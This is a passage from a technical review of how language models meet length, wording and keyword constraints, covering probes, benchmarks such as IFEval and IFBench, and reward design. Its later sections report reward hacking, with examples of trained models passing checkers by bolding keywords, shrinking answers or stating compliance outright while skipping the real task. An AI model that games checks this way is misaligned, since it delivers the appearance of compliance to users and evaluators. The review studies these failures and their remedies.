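The usual tool is a probe, a small program trained to predict a quantity from a model's internal activations. Chen and Wan trained probes to predict how many of up to five required keywords a model had already used. The predictions correlated with the true number at 0.85 to 0.90, and they concluded that models may keep a record of which constraints they have met. However, the number of keywords used can only rise as the sentence goes on, so a probe that detected only the position in the sentence would also do fairly well. The best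 predictions came from Falcon, which included all the keywords least often (55% of the time), so whatever the probe detected wasn't enough to make the model comply.

Moon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Length Representations in Large Language Models*, went further by changing the activations of models that shortened sentences by leaving out less important words. A probe on the output of the second attention layer in Llama 2 7B could predict how many tokens the model had written so far, explaining at least 95% of the variance. That is not very surprising, since models of this kind receive each token's position. The researchers also multiplied the outputs of the few units most closely related to length. When the prompt gave detailed length information, negative multipliers made the summaries longer and positive ones made them shorter, even if the researchers changed only one unit. Changing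 the units least related to length had little effect. These models therefore use some internal signal to control length, but counting tokens since the start of the answer does not give the number of words in the current sentence.

The most detailed account of internal counting comes from a neighbouring task. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, breaks lines in text of fixed width. Suppose each line holds at most 50 characters and the current one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters. The next word, "aluminum", needs nine more with its space, so the model should predict a line break. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which fits. The model never sees the lines laid out on a page, and nobody states the width, so it has to infer the limit from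 earlier lines and keep count of the current one. It does this in four steps:

1. Attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Five heads in the first layer already account for 93% of the variance in the character count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97%.
2. The model represents the total as a point on a curve that winds through six dimensions of its activations. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 different counts apart, whereas a winding curve fits them into a small space.
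3. Other heads compare the count with the line width, which the model represents on a similar curve. Each head rotates the two curves so that a count lines up with a slightly larger width, and it responds most strongly at a certain distance from the end of the line. Several heads with different distances together give the number of characters left.
4. Near the end of the computation, the model represents the characters left and the length of the likely next word in almost perpendicular directions. A single flat boundary then separates words that fit from words that don't.

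Gurnee and colleagues confirmed that the model uses this count. When they replaced the activations for 42 characters with the average activations for another count, the model's prediction of a line break changed to match. Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the model's prediction errors where a line break came next, but had little effect elsewhere.

A language model can thus keep a running count, compare it with a limit and allow for the next word, all without writing the count out. The same kind of mechanism could count words since the last full stop. Nobody has shown that it does, and it would probably work less well, because text wrapped at a fixed width is common in training data while sentences written to a stated number of words are rare. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the line-breaking behaviour in open models from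 several families and concluded that size alone doesn't determine how well a model does it. Differences in training data may also affect this.

The character count that Gurnee and colleagues found is also approximate. Their probes for it had a typical error of 5 characters. If a model used a count with normally distributed errors of that size to decide when to end a sentence, it would hit an exact character target about 8% of the time. This figure is only an illustration, because later layers may have a more accurate count, but it suggests why a model that wraps lines well could still fail COLLIE's task of writing a sentence of exactly 82 characters.

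If models gradually lost track of constraints, errors should become more common later in an answer. Vasileva measured this for one lexical constraint, a ban on a certain letter. In 4,022 answers that broke the ban in their actual content, the first violation typically came 8% of the way through. She concludes that models usually use the letter right away or not at all. But the first violation would also come early if a model ignored the ban. A letter that appears in one word out of five has about an even chance of appearing in the first three words, or 6% of the way through a 50-word answer. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the first violation typically came 44% of the way through, which looks more like an occasional slip, though this is based on only 34 answers. Her results include no comparable figures for sentence counts or lengths.

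### Committing to words too early

Even a model that counts words perfectly could begin a clause too long to finish in the words that remain. GPT-4's difficulty with fixed last words in COLLIE and its many misses by one word fit this explanation.

Two earlier results suggest that writing left to right, with no chance to revise, is seldom the main problem. T5 with the tracker couldn't revise, yet it usually hit its sentence lengths. The diffusion model that Cardei and colleagues tested could revise, but it still failed without enforcement.

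Models may also plan their length in advance. Zhang, Du and colleagues tried to predict the length of a whole response from the model's activations at its first token. In Qwen2.5 7B, predictions from the early layers were almost useless, but they improved sharply at about the tenth layer. They were most accurate for the model trained with both methods, which the team takes as evidence of better planning. But the prompt contained the requested length, and the predictions could have relied on that alone. In that case, any training that makes outputs follow requests more closely would improve the predictions, whether or not the model plans. A fairer test would check whether the first token's activations distinguish long from short responses to the same requested length.

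Even if a model plans a sentence's total length, it might not plan the wording of the ending. To measure how often the opening words rule out a natural ending of the right length, researchers could take a 13-word sentence that missed a 12-word target, cut it after the ninth word, and have the model write many endings. If some natural ending takes exactly three words, the target was still reachable after the ninth word.

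### Checking and trying again

If models miss targets because they don't check their work, asking them to check should help. Vasileva gave three models their own answers and asked them to check and revise. The all-pass rate rose by 11.5 percentage points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but didn't change for Claude 4.7 Opus. After revision, GPT-5.5's all-pass rate dropped below half at eight constraints instead of seven. The comparison is approximate because some second attempts failed to run.

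A model can correct only the errors it detects. In Chen and Wan's yes-or-no tests, approving every text would have matched most open models even on the easy keyword constraint, with an F1 of 91.4 against 90.4 for the larger Llama 2 model. Today's models are much stronger, but one that miscounts a sentence while writing may well miscount it again on review. A program can count reliably, but the program-generated feedback that Yao and colleagues gave GPT-4 may have helped no more than extra attempts.

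Vasileva measured the value of extra attempts separately. GPT-5.2, Claude 4.6 Opus and Llama 4 Maverick each wrote five answers to every prompt, and the prompt counted as passed if any answer met all its constraints. For Claude, the number of constraints at which the all-pass rate drops below half rose from three to five. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the share of prompts passed would be

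1 − (1 − p)⁵

For p = 1/3, this gives 87%, a gain of 53 percentage points, which is about the largest the formula allows. The largest gains Vasileva observed were only 22 to 24 points, even though the five answers were nearly always different texts. She concludes that models repeat the same failure from one attempt to the next.

Variation between prompts would explain the result just as well. Suppose a model has a 60% chance on each attempt at 56% of the prompts and no chance at the rest. It would pass about a third of the prompts on the first attempt and 55% within five, a gain of 22 points. Some of the prompts that it can't pass might contain conflicts that her compatibility check missed, or require a format that a checker parses incorrectly. Retries helped less than one might hope in her data, but this doesn't establish that the model makes the same mistake each time.

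### Planning, reasoning and room to work

Planning should help with almost all of these problems, yet in Vasileva's third experiment it made no difference. She told Claude 4.7 Opus, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to plan before writing, and compared the results with a control that had the same token limit but no such instruction. For k constraints, the fitted per-constraint rates were:

| Condition | Formula | k = 1 | k = 8 |
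|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 93.0% × 0.948^(k−1) | 93.0% | 64.0% |
| Told to plan | 90.2% × 0.952^(k−1) | 90.2% | 63.9% |

Claude and GPT-5.5 followed the instruction every time, while DeepSeek followed it 56% of the time. GPT-5.5 did slightly worse with a plan. Its all-pass rate dropped below half at seven constraints, compared with eight without a plan.

This seems to conflict with the results of reasoning models. On *LexInstructEval*, OpenAI's o3 met every constraint in 70.2% of its answers. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released the same month without reasoning training, did so in 34.9%. Three other OpenAI reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and o4-mini) scored between 64.6% and 67.3%. Stray opening lines or markdown can't explain the difference, because the loose rule raises o3's score by 4.0 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 4.7.

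But *LexInstructEval*'s conclusion that reasoning models consistently do better is too broad. Several open reasoning models, including QwQ 32B (34.1%) and Qwen3 235B (34.6%), did no better than Kimi K2 (36.1%), which doesn't reason first. That comparison is somewhat unfair to them, since Kimi K2 has about a trillion parameters, and even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 reached 33.8%. Comparing pairs of related models is more informative. The distilled models below learned from reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1.

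| Comparison model | Score | Related reasoning model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 29.9% | DeepSeek-R1 | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 25.5% | Distilled Qwen 32B | 24.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 22.8% | Distilled Qwen 14B | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22.7% | Distilled Qwen 7B | 18.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, itself a reasoning model | 33.8% | Distilled Qwen3 8B | 24.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 scored almost 9 percentage points higher than its non-reasoning counterpart, but models trained to imitate its reasoning did not improve. Both models in the last row reason before they answer, so the 9.5-point gap between them must come from how they were trained or how they use the reasoning. For example, training on long solutions to mathematics problems could teach a model to write at length without teaching it to number the words of a draft.

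This may also explain why Vasileva's planning instruction made no difference. A plan such as "five sentences, with rain in the second" sets the content of each sentence but doesn't count its words. A model gains more from drafting the sentence in full, numbering its words, revising it until the number is right and copying the result into the answer. The count is then written in the text instead of kept in activations, and the model can discard a sentence that it can't finish within the word limit. Reasoning models can do this without being told, so an instruction to plan would add little to what the models in the experiment already did.

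Models need a large enough token limit. DeepSeek V4 Pro did much better in the control of Vasileva's planning experiment, which had a larger token limit and no planning instruction, than in her main test. Each added constraint cut its per-constraint rate to 73.0% of the previous value in the main test and to 87.7% in the control. With eight constraints, it would therefore keep 11% of its single-constraint rate in the main test and 40% in the control. The gain may come partly from longer reasoning and partly from answers no longer being cut off.

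o3's large lead over GPT-4.1 can't be credited to reasoning alone, because OpenAI may have changed much else between the two. A cleaner experiment would give one model a single request, such as five sentences with 12 words in the third, under a fixed token limit. It would compare answers the model writes directly, after planning the content, and after writing a draft with numbered words. If the numbered draft removed most of the errors and the plan removed few, the main cause would be that the model loses count, which it would already be able to correct.

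## Whether a score carries over to new wordings, new constraints and useful answers

A model that passes 90% of prompts asking for "exactly 8 words" may do worse when the request is worded differently, when the constraint is not in the benchmark, or when the answer must also be useful. Most benchmarks reveal little about these cases because they use one or a few wordings for each constraint, test a fixed list of constraint types, and score only the form of the answer.

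### The same requirement in other words

Zhan and colleagues designed WISE so that only the wording changes. It has 100 short questions, such as "Name the largest planet in the solar system", divided evenly among target lengths of 5, 8, 10 and 12 words. Thirteen models answered every question three times under each wording, and the same program counted the words in every answer by splitting at white space.

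| Wording | Pass rate | Average error (words) |
|---|---|---|
| "Do not fail to answer using exactly N words." | 50.1% | 0.67 |
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 49.5% | 0.71 |
| "Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words." | 46.9% | 0.83 |
| "Never use more or fewer than N words." | 40.8% | 0.91 |
| "Do not use more or fewer than N words." | 39.0% | 1.00 |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 28.9% | 2.96 |

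These rates pool 11 of the models, leaving out the two Gemini models with very short saved answers. Zhan and colleagues set a model apart if it hit each target above 5 at most 1% of the time and its average answer grew by less than a word from the smallest target to the largest. Such a model doesn't adjust its answers to the number under any wording, so its results can't show the effect of changing the wording.

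Negative phrasing alone doesn't explain the differences, since the double negative at the top of the table did as well as the plain request. To look for other causes, the team tested nine of the models on two longer positive wordings:

| Wording | Nine models | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer using exactly N words." | 54.9% | 80.7% | 58.3% |
| "Your answer should consist of a total of exactly N words." | 48.2% | 64.3% | 55.0% |
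| "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N." | 36.7% | 35.7% | 56.7% |
| "Avoid using any number of words other than N." | 33.8% | 83.0% | 42.0% |

Moving the number to the end of a positive sentence lowered scores by 18.2 percentage points, almost as much as the "avoid" wording did. The number's position probably doesn't explain the drop, because the other long wording has the number as its second-to-last word and lowered scores by only 6.7 points. Perhaps models respond best to the familiar phrase "exactly 8 words", which the third wording breaks up. The effect also varies by model. Claude Opus 4.8 lost 45 points on the third wording and none on the "avoid" wording, while GPT-5.5 showed nearly the reverse pattern.

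A further panel of prompts tested four more wordings that asked models to avoid or exclude other lengths. All four scored below the plain wording, by 12.2 to 30.5 points. The lowest score, 18.7%, was for "Use no word count except N", which is odd English. With that wording, 9.3% of answers had at most two words, such as "Jupiter" when the target was five. Ambiguity can't be the whole cause of the lower scores, because models also did worse on a wording that people found clear. When five people judged whether each wording required exactly N words, all five always said yes for "Your answer should have no length other than N words". Models passed only 36.9% of the prompts with that wording, against 49.2% for the plain wording in the same panel.

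Zhan and colleagues propose reporting two extra numbers. If C(f) is the pass rate under wording f, then

worst-form compliance = min C(f)

wording gap = max C(f) − min C(f)

For the six original wordings, the worst-form rate is 28.9% and the gap is 21.2 points. Both depend on which wordings the evaluator tries. Claude Opus 4.8 scored at least 78.3% on each of the original six, with a gap of 4 points, but it scored 24.0% on "Use no word count except N", which raised its gap to 56.7 points in the later panel. Adding a wording can only lower the worst-form rate or leave it unchanged, so two evaluators can compare worst-form rates only if they use the same list.

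Wording also changed which model did better. Under "Use no word count except N", 24.1% of model pairs swapped order compared with the plain wording, and Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from first place to fifth. When the team ran the plain wording in two separate panels, 5 of the 55 pairs (9.1%) swapped order between runs, so some swaps would happen even without a change in wording. The 24.1% is clearly above that rate, but the 7.4% of pairs that swapped under "Avoid exceeding or falling short of N words" is no more than a rerun would produce.

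WISE caps outputs at 120 tokens, which is plenty for a 12-word answer but not for drafting several sentences and numbering their words. It also ran GPT-5.5 with reasoning switched off. GPT-5.5 passed 62.7% of the plain requests, compared with 98.4% on Vasileva's single-constraint prompts, though many of her constraints were easier. A model that reasoned first could restate any of these wordings as "exactly 8 words" before answering, so the gaps between wordings would probably shrink.

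Other constraints are sensitive to wording too. For six models, the pass rate on requests for 8 to 12 words fell from 89.4% under the positive wording to 80.6% under "avoid". The pass rate for using a keyword exactly once fell from 77.4% to 44.3%, mostly because models left the word out, as if the request had banned it. For valid JSON, the average pass rate rose from 13.1% to 20.6% under "avoid", but only because GPT-4o mini went from 7.0% to 55.0%. The average of the other five models fell slightly. WISE has no constraints on sentence counts or on a word's place in a text, so it doesn't measure how much wording affects scores on those.

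### Constraints that models have not practised

By 2025 IFEval no longer separated good models from weak ones. Pyatkin and colleagues note that models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. On their 58 new constraint types, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. *STAIF* (2026), a paper on training models to follow complex instructions, gives all-pass rates for both benchmarks under the strict rule:

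| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 86.4% | 39.7% |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's 25 constraint types, meaning that they learned those constraints without learning to follow constraints in general. The gap between IFEval and IFBench scores isn't enough to show this, because IFBench is also harder. Even a person who had never seen either test would find it easier to avoid commas than to write only words whose lengths are prime numbers. A fair comparison would need new constraints that are as easy as the old ones.

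Training for constraints does matter, however. *STAIF* trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, and it averaged 52.7% on IFBench against 46.4% for the much larger Gemini 2.5, although both scored 92.0% on IFEval.

IFBench is still in use in late 2026. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a list of the benchmarks run by that independent tester, includes it, and developers quote it in their own reports. It also still has room at the top for many models. *ComplexIF* (2026), which introduced a harder benchmark with several turns of conversation, ran IFBench in November on seven open models with reasoning switched off, and some of them scored near 45%. With 300 prompts, the 95% margin of error at that level is

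1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 300) = 5.6 percentage points

IFBench can distinguish models whose scores are ten points apart, but not reliably those that differ by three or four. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), the report on a model built to run on a user's own device, averages four runs over 294 tasks. Averaging reduces the randomness of individual answers but can't remove the error from having so few tasks.

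A model's rank carries over to a new benchmark better than its score does. Seven models' rankings by strict all-pass rate on IFBench had a correlation of 0.82 with their rankings on *ComplexIF*, but each model's *ComplexIF* score was only 46% to 67% of its IFBench score. Seven models is a small sample for a correlation, and the models that changed places had IFBench scores within the margin of error of each other.

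### Training on the checker

Reinforcement learning, which Zhang, Du and colleagues used to train models on length, can also take its scores from a benchmark's checkers. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. For each of the several answers that the model writes to a prompt, Pyatkin and colleagues add up the verdicts:

reward = Σᵢ vᵢ × mᵢ × wᵢ

Here vᵢ is the checker's result for the i-th constraint, while mᵢ and wᵢ are a multiplier and a weight that set how much the constraint counts. Suppose a prompt asks for three sentences with "rain" in the second, and both constraints count equally. If four answers meet two, one, one and none of the constraints, the average reward is 1. The training method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with this average, then makes the answer that met both constraints more likely and the one that met neither less likely. If all four answers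 had the same reward, the checker would provide no training signal for that prompt.

The team trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3, an open Ai2 model already trained on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). The new training prompts combined IFEval's constraints with 29 new types of constraint.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% |
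| IFBench | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| IFBench, word constraints | 7.0% | 48.1% |
| IFBench, format | 35.2% | 64.3% |
| IFBench, sentence constraints | 13.3% | 36.7% |
| IFBench, counts | 45.3% | 53.1% |

The model improved on IFBench, but the gains overstate how well it handles unfamiliar constraints. One word-position template appears in both the training and test lists, and several other training templates closely resemble test templates. For example, the model was trained to write one palindrome and to copy a span of text marked by character positions, while the test tasks require ten palindromes and mark the span by word positions. The word category, which includes both the palindromes and the shared template, improved most.

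The sentence category has only three templates. If they appear as often as the average template, the category has 15 to 30 prompts, and the 23-point rise is a difference of four to seven answers.

Pyatkin and colleagues tested whether a model learns a general skill or only the numbers it practised. They trained one model on targets outside the test range. For "at most N sentences", N ran from 20 to 40 in training and from 1 to 20 in the test. This model consistently scored lower on IFEval than one trained on the test range. A model trained on a wider range that included the test values did about as well as the one trained on the test range, and often better.

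The result, like T5's failure on untrained sentence numbers, suggests that the model partly learned the specific numbers used in training. But it may have done worse on tight sentence limits because it had almost no practice at keeping answers short. Ordinary answers seldom exceed 20 sentences, so when the maximum is between 20 and 40, nearly every answer passes and gets the same reward. Using exact sentence counts in both ranges would settle which explanation is right. Training on low limits and testing on high ones wouldn't, because the test would be too easy. The published scores also cover IFEval as a whole, so they don't isolate performance on sentence limits.

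The model's IFEval score fell most when training left out the whole category of length or keyword constraints, and it barely changed when training left out capital letters or format. Models evidently don't learn length control from practice on other constraints, so a developer who wants it has to train for it.

### Compliant answers that do not help

The same training made Tülu's answers less useful. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares each answer with one from a reference model, its score fell from 33.5 to 21.3. Its scores on mathematics and general knowledge fell by only one or two points, so it had kept most of its ability even though its open-ended answers were worse.

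In an extreme case reported by Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, and added that the answer must have at least 972 words, contain five given words, one of them at least five times, and highlight six sections. The model wrote the required words in bold repeatedly and did not attempt the calculation. This is over-optimization, also called reward hacking, because the model scored well on the checker without doing what the checker was meant to encourage.

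Models trained to satisfy constraints commonly shorten their answers, and a short text has fewer places to break a rule. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B on the constraints that Pyatkin and colleagues had released for training. The typical answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) report a case in which a user wanted definitions of four musical forms as a list with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model passed the check with a list of the four names and no definitions.

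Yoon and colleagues also tested leading models on IFBench and had three other models rate how well each answer served the original request. Compliance varied widely between models, so the benchmark still distinguishes between them, but the models that complied more tended to give worse answers. DeepSeek V4 Pro's explanation of a topic was rated 9.33 out of 10 when the prompt had no constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the checker but was rated 2.00.

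Part of the trade-off between compliance and quality is unavoidable. Some of IFBench's constraints, such as writing without any spaces, make every compliant answer worse, while a model that ignores them keeps its quality. Compliance and quality could therefore be negatively related even if no model took shortcuts. Such constraints explain the training results less well. Yoon and colleagues trained five small models on the checker alone, and quality fell by 1.26 points out of 10 on prompts that the model had passed both before and after training. The constraint on each prompt was the same, and the model had already met it with a better answer before training.

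A model can score high on IFBench without giving useful answers. The clearest example is a version of Qwen2.5 7B that Pyatkin and colleagues trained to follow constraints without the usual chat training. It scored 53.7% on IFBench, above GPT-4.1, but only 1.1 on AlpacaEval.

### Rewards that also cover content

The remedy that Pyatkin and colleagues tried adds a reward model, a program trained on human preferences that rates the answer as a whole. If V is the checker's reward and S the rating, the final reward is

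- V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7
- V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7
- V if V ≤ 0

The threshold of 7 is close to the average rating. Suppose a single constraint is worth 1. A good answer that meets it scores 2, a poor answer that meets it scores 0.5, and an answer that misses it scores 0, however helpful it is. So the useless list of keywords scores lower than a good compliant answer but higher than a good answer that is one word too long.

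Yoon and colleagues avoid a separate reward model. They start from Bayes' rule, which for a request x, a constraint c and an answer y gives

p(y | x, c) ∝ p(c | y, x) × p(y | x)

The checker stands in for p(c | y, x), the probability that the answer meets the constraint. Its reward leaves out p(y | x), how likely the answer would be if the user had made the same request without the constraint. For example, "Preludes, caprichos, romances, ballads" is an unlikely reply to a request for definitions. The model's probabilities from before the training can be used to measure p(y | x), averaged over tokens so that long answers aren't at a disadvantage.

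Rewarding that probability directly fails because repetitive text is highly predictable. In a test on the smallest model, answers grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens of mostly repeated phrases, and their quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The team therefore gives a bonus only within a range. The untrained model answers each prompt once with the constraint and once without it, and the probabilities of these two answers set the lower and upper limits. An answer inside the range gets a bonus of 0.1 if it meets at least one constraint. An answer below the range keeps only the checker's reward, and one above it gets no reward. The bonus is small, but GRPO learns from differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, and when all of them pass the checker, the bonus can be the only difference.

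Both remedies give up much of the gain in compliance:

| Training | IFBench before | IFBench after | Quality before | Quality after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3, checker only | 25.5% | 44.6% | 33.5 (AlpacaEval) | 21.3 |
| Tülu 3, checker and reward model | 25.5% | 30% | 33.5 (AlpacaEval) | 31.6 |
| Five small models, checker only | 27.0% | 44.9% | 4.51 out of 10 | 2.96 |
| Five small models, checker and probability range | 27.0% | 34.6% | 4.51 out of 10 | 4.59 |

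Pyatkin and colleagues describe their mixed reward as scoring slightly lower on instruction following. That description fits IFEval, where the model still reached 86.1%, but on IFBench it kept less than a quarter of the gain. The probability range kept a little over two fifths. Some of the lost gain had no value, since it came from answers like the list of four names. Counting only the answers that both pass the checker and reach a minimum quality would show how much useful compliance each method adds.

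Goldstein and colleagues included content requirements among the constraints. In each training task, the model must write a document with a given outline, and the requirements for a section may include its language, how many times it uses a word and the points it must discuss. A program checks the form and a language model judges the content. Answers no longer shrank, and the model's score on the team's own benchmark rose from 42.3% to 82.2%. On IFBench, however, its score rose only from 27.0% to 27.8%, while the same model reached 43.0% after training on the older constraints. Models seem to learn mainly the constraints that the reward covers, whether or not the reward also depends on content quality.

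Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *VERIF*, split the checking in a similar way. Code checks length, format and keywords, a reasoning model (QwQ 32B) checks style and content, and the reward is the average of the two verdicts. They trained a version of Tülu 3 from before its preference training, and its strict all-pass rate on IFEval rose from 68.4% to 84.5%. The rate was 74.7% with only the code checks and 81.7% when the reasoning model judged everything.

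Splitting the checks between code and QwQ suits what each does well. When one of two answers broke a length, format or keyword constraint, code identified the better answer 60.6% of the time and QwQ 31.5%. Random choice would do better than QwQ, so ties presumably counted as errors. QwQ was weakest on keywords and lengths, which supports leaving the counting to a program. QwQ also needs a lot of computing power. It ran on eight high-end processors, and scoring took about 80% of the training time. A 7-billion-parameter judge needed only one processor and brought the IFEval result to 80.0%.

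AlpacaEval rose from 7.9 to 22.0 during the same training, so checking for constraints doesn't always make answers worse. But this model had far more room to improve than the one Pyatkin and colleagues trained, and the two finished at almost the same level, 22.0 and 21.3. The teams' measurements aren't strictly comparable, since they report different AlpacaEval scores for the same starting models. Peng and colleagues would need to train the later, preference-tuned version to show that their reward prevents the loss. Their other model, which reasons before answering, fell from 16.6 to 15.5.

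A judge of content can be fooled too. If a story must have a happy ending, a model might just add "this story has a happy ending" as its last line. Sharma, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *UNSPECIFIC*, look for this superficial compliance by having a model summarize each answer to a quarter of its length and then checking the constraints again on the summary. They reason that anything central to the text should survive. They also draw each set of 39 constraints from what two similar articles have in common, so that a model can't pass by copying details of one article from the prompt. They replace any constraints that an answer would meet without being told to.

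For news articles, GPT-5 Mini met 80.8% of these constraints in its full answers and 38.5% in the summaries. Most of that drop seems to come from length, because the model met only 41.5% when it wrote a short article directly. The evidence of superficial compliance is stronger for Llama 3 8B, which met 6.9% in its summaries and 21.3% in short articles it wrote directly.

Sharma and colleagues have not yet used the summary test as a training reward. It could only check content, because a summary of a five-sentence answer no longer has five sentences. A program would still have to count the sentences in the original answer.
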